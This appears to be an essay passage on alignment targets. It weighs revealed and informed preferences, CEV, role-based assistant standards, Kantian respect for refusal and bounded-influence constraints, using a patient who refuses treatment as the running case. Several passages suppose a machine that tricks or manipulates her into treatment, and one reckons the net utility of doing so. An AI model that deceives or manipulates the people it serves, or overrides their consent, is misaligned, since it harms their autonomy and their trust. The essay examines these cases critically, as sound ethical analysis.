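Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes three objections to serving revealed preferences, which are the ones people show through their behaviour:

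- People want things that harm them, because they misjudge the effects, are addicted, discount the future steeply or want to hurt themselves.
- People have preferences about how others live, including strangers' sexuality, and some want others to suffer.
- People adapt to injustice. The economist Amartya Sen observed that someone who has had few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than someone from a richer background. A machine that gave such a person only what she asked for would help to keep her deprived.

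Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, also asks why revealed preferences should have any authority. Studying people's choices shows what they choose, but they may choose badly.

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, describes a patient who refuses a treatment she needs because she is afraid of the pain, even though she knows the treatment would be best for her overall. Gabriel considers several aims a machine could have, which lead to different responses to her refusal.

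| Aim | What the machine goes by | The frightened patient |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | It cancels the treatment |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It favours the treatment if a rational version of her would accept the pain |
| Interests | What is objectively good for her | It favours the treatment, but has to weigh her health against her autonomy |
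| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | It depends on how those values rank health and consent |

Informed preferences leave out mistakes that come from ignorance or poor reasoning. But the designer has to decide what counts as rational, and as David Hume argued, a well-informed and logical person can still want to hurt himself or others. Some philosophers reply that reason also rules out worthless aims, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which aims are worthless. Interests are less controversial, since most people agree that health, shelter, education and friendship are good for a person. But stealing may be in someone's interest, and punishing an innocent scapegoat may be in a society's interest if it prevents a riot.

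Gabriel therefore favors values, in the form of principles that combine a person's instructions with limits such as a ban on harming others. This leaves open which principles to use and who may choose them. Because reasonable people disagree about morality, Gabriel thinks finding a fair way to choose principles is more important than discovering the true moral theory.

### What people would want if they were wiser

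Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the most ambitious version of informed preferences, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together.

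Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred has decided on box A, but his volition is for box B. Now suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. He would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred, so his volition does not include it. Unlike Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, Yudkowsky's approach relies on Fred's own standards, so a sadist with no wish to be kinder might keep his sadism.

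The machine would work roughly as follows:

1. It models people's minds and predicts what they would want after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and changing themselves as they wish to.
2. It gives a prediction less weight if it is uncertain or contradictory, or if the present person would find it incomprehensible.
3. It looks for wishes that many people would share and few would strongly oppose. Strength matters as well as numbers, so a firm wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a muddled one held by 60%.
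4. It acts on these wishes, but needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the predictions are too chaotic, it stops or calls a programmer.

Yudkowsky treats these rules as provisional, because the machine's first task is to work out what people would want to replace the machine with. He wants to avoid making today's morality permanent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. With CEV, the machine could have allowed for how they would have changed their minds.

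The patient would probably accept the treatment if she were as brave as she wishes to be, so her volition favours it. It is less clear whether the machine may override her refusal. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should give way when a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. He adds that machines need different precautions, and suggests that CEV should set a few background rules instead of managing the details of individual lives. That would probably leave the decision to her.

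CEV is hard to define and perhaps even harder to check. If the Greeks looked at the result before running the machine, the lack of glorious deaths would horrify them, and they might reject real moral progress. If they didn't look, a programming error could destroy the world. People today would face the same choice, because a surprising answer could come from greater wisdom or from a mistake. According to Arbital, CEV is much too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI.

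Malicious people could also exploit the way the machine combines volitions. Suppose a negotiation starts from a lottery in which everyone has the same chance of becoming dictator, and one person in a hundred wants to create hell for everyone else. If a good future is worth 1 to the other 99% and hell is worth −100, the lottery is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. They would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell, an outcome worth 0. Yudkowsky credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg and agrees that the negotiation should not start from such a lottery. Arbital also suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors veto the result, in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish. This would restore some of the influence of the builders' own values, which CEV was meant to limit.

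### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton doubt that anyone knows how to put CEV into practice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they propose that a machine should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them.

They argue that developers already do something like this. A rater who says which of two answers is more helpful is judging the answers by a standard, not reporting what she wants for herself, so her judgment is evidence about the standard. They also argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so preferences can be incomplete or change. A reward function may be good enough for buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality, but not for an assistant that helps with someone's whole life.

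An AI assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. It should stay uncertain about what the person wants, admit when a choice has no clear best answer, and let the person's values develop without manipulating them. It should also respect other people, so if an angry user wants to hurt someone, it might try to calm the user and refuse any request to help cause the harm.

A good assistant would presumably explain the treatment to the frightened patient, look for ways to reduce the pain, and leave the choice to her. Machines in other roles would have other duties. A scheduling program might only need to cancel her appointment, while a surgical robot should not operate without her consent. People who disagree about how to live could still agree on many of these duties, which makes the proposal more practical than a single machine that maximises everyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and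 colleagues argue that developers would have no incentive to build such an impartial machine anyway.

The ideal leaves some hard cases unsettled. A good assistant respects the patient's autonomy but also recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. If she values her health and asks to cancel, these requirements conflict, and somebody has to write a more specific standard.

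Negotiation may also produce a bad standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive and that most raters may fail to notice insults to a minority. They suggest giving more weight to the people most at risk of harm, or giving a veto to some people, such as copyright holders whose stories a model might copy. But someone has to decide who gets the veto, and people negotiating over standards can have the same reasons as strategic raters to misreport their views.

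### Respect for a refusal

Wright, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, likes Russell's idea of machines that learn people's objectives but does not think the machines should treat those objectives as preferences. He wants them to interpret what people do as attempts to act autonomously in Immanuel Kant's sense, which means acting out of respect for moral law. Kant called people's rational capacity to do this "humanity".

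According to Wright, a machine that maximises preference satisfaction might decide that the patient "really" wants the treatment and force or manipulate her into having it. If she strongly objected to manipulation, the machine would help her overcome her fear, but only to get her treated. A Kantian machine would respect her refusal first and help her with her fear second. Both machines might start by offering the same reassurance, but they would act differently if it failed and a trick would work.

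Part of Wright's argument is mistaken. Wright says an economic account has to treat the refusal as an error that better information would correct, because it cannot represent someone who knows what is best and doesn't do it. But the learner Evans and colleagues built can represent people who foresee that they will give in to temptation. A similar learner could infer that the patient values her recovery and gives too much weight to the pain because it comes first. This makes Wright's practical worry more serious, because a machine that is confident her refusal is a lapse has a reason to get around it.

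Wright does not explain how a machine would recognise a person's will. One patient may refuse out of panic and another after long thought, and a machine that observes only the refusals cannot tell them apart. It could respect both, but this is harder to defend when an addict refuses help or when someone has deliberately frightened the patient. Helping a patient overcome her fear means changing what she wants, so the machine needs a standard for which ways of changing her are acceptable.

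### Governing how preferences form

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran argue that machines inevitably influence preferences, since even asking a question can do so. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even though the odds are the same. A machine that asks a patient what she wants has to choose how to describe the treatment. Kanwal and Tran therefore want to govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it.

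They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. The patient's fear is an immediate want, and it conflicts with her goal of getting well. The machine should maximise its estimate of her well-being over time, within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** It must not cause too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- **Reflective endorsement:** She must not be too dissatisfied with the result when she looks back at the end.
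- **Bounded influence:** It must not move her preferences too far from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The machine could correct an exaggerated idea of the pain or help her plan how to cope with it, but it could not exaggerate the danger of refusing. The formula for bounded influence is:

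Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step t

Δ(t) is the distance at step t between her expected preferences with the machine and those under the baseline policy. B limits the sum of these distances, and δ limits each one.

This formula can penalise the wrong kind of influence. Suppose the patient's willingness to have the treatment would stay at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the baseline. If the machine permanently raises it to 0.5, the distance is 0.3 at every step, and the total reaches 3 after ten steps. If the machine frightens her into agreeing for a single step, after which she returns to 0.2, the total is 0.3. With B = 1 and δ = 0.3, the formula permits the brief manipulation but forbids the lasting help. The other constraints might still rule out the manipulation.

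Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch and leave the limits, the distance measure and the baseline open. The choice of baseline could decide the patient's case. Persuading her counts as influence if the baseline is no machine at all, but not if it is a good doctor who would have persuaded her anyway. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction or discrimination, where leaving preferences alone preserves the harm. Reflective endorsement, like the final reward that Carroll and colleagues examined, is a weak safeguard on its own, because a patient whom the machine tricked into treatment might well be grateful.

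### The case for keeping preferences

Russell's definition of preferences is broad enough to meet some of these objections. He defines them as rankings of whole futures, which include how people are treated as well as how things turn out. The patient can prefer a future in which she chooses freely to one in which a machine tricks her, even if she recovers in both. Russell also argues that people do not want to become so dependent on machines that they lose their own abilities. A machine that served their preferences would therefore sometimes refuse to do simple tasks for them, such as tying their shoelaces.

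The patient can also wish that she were less afraid. Armstrong's research agenda formally accounts for such second-order wishes. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the agenda starts with many simple preferences, sorts them by level, and combines them from the top level down into a single utility function. Her wish to be less afraid could then affect how much her fear counts.

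Russell also thinks that putting values into machines is dangerous, because the values are very hard to get right and mistakes could be catastrophic. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports Russell's reply to the objection that people's values differ too much for this kind of alignment. Russell says that a machine that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would reflect those differences automatically. For example, if an action affected only people with communitarian values, the machine would follow those values.

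But Russell adds that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life outweighs that belief "every time". Adding up preferences does not guarantee this, since the preferences of enough believers could outweigh those of one victim. So Russell is relying on a limit from another source, which supports Gabriel's view that a machine also needs principles.

A better argument for keeping preferences is that machines would have to learn any substitute from the same fallible people. CEV needs accurate models of biased minds, and role-based standards need judgments from raters who may be inconsistent or dishonest. Asking people about their values does not solve this if the training method treats every answer alike, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that RLHF does not distinguish a deep moral commitment from a superficial preference.

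More data would not remove these errors. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) lists biases that remain however many people take part, such as differences between those who answer and those who don't, or a tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests. Suppose 50% of the public want blunt answers from a chatbot, but 60% of the people who volunteer as raters do. With 100 volunteers, the estimate will usually be within about ten points of 60%. With 10,000, it will usually be within one point, so the developer will be more confident in a figure that is still about ten points too high.

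Rodemann and colleagues would rather align machines with explicit rules that people accept than with how people behave. One such rule, transitivity, is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. People often agree with this rule and then break it. Rodemann and colleagues describe a questionnaire that applies the rule after each answer and skips any question whose answer follows from earlier ones, so the final ranking is always consistent.

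The questionnaire can hide an inconsistency without resolving it. Suppose someone would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the questions compare A with B and then B with C, A ranks first. If they compare B with C and then C with A, B ranks first. Whoever orders the questions can therefore choose the winner, much as someone who assigns work to raters can influence what a model learns.

Rodemann and colleagues also compare two methods of generating text. The first scored higher on a formula that rewards coherence and variety, and the second on resemblance to human writing. Human judges chose the first method's text as more coherent 66% of the time. This is evidence that imitating people can be worse than following a rule, but that evidence consists of human preferences. A designer who rejects preferences as the target may still need them to check whether a rule works.

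### Objections that survive

The complaint that preferences are shallow or selfish applies to systems trained on clicks or quick ratings, but not to Russell's definition. Wright's objection to treating consent as something to trade off is harder to answer. Suppose a patient values recovery at 10 and being tricked at −3. If persuasion fails, a machine that maximises her preference satisfaction will trick her, because the net gain is 7. Counting her wish for autonomy as a preference only determines how large the benefit must be before the machine overrides that wish. The designer could give consent absolute priority, but unless the patient does too, that priority comes from the designer's values.

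Gabriel's objection about adaptation also still holds. A woman who has been deprived all her life might watch both of Russell's films and choose the poorer life because she believes it is all she deserves. A machine that was better at learning preferences would only identify this one more accurately. Discounting it requires a view about what she is entitled to, which cannot come from her preferences. The critics are right that the designer needs such a view, but a machine that learned it from her society might learn it from people who have adapted to the same injustice.
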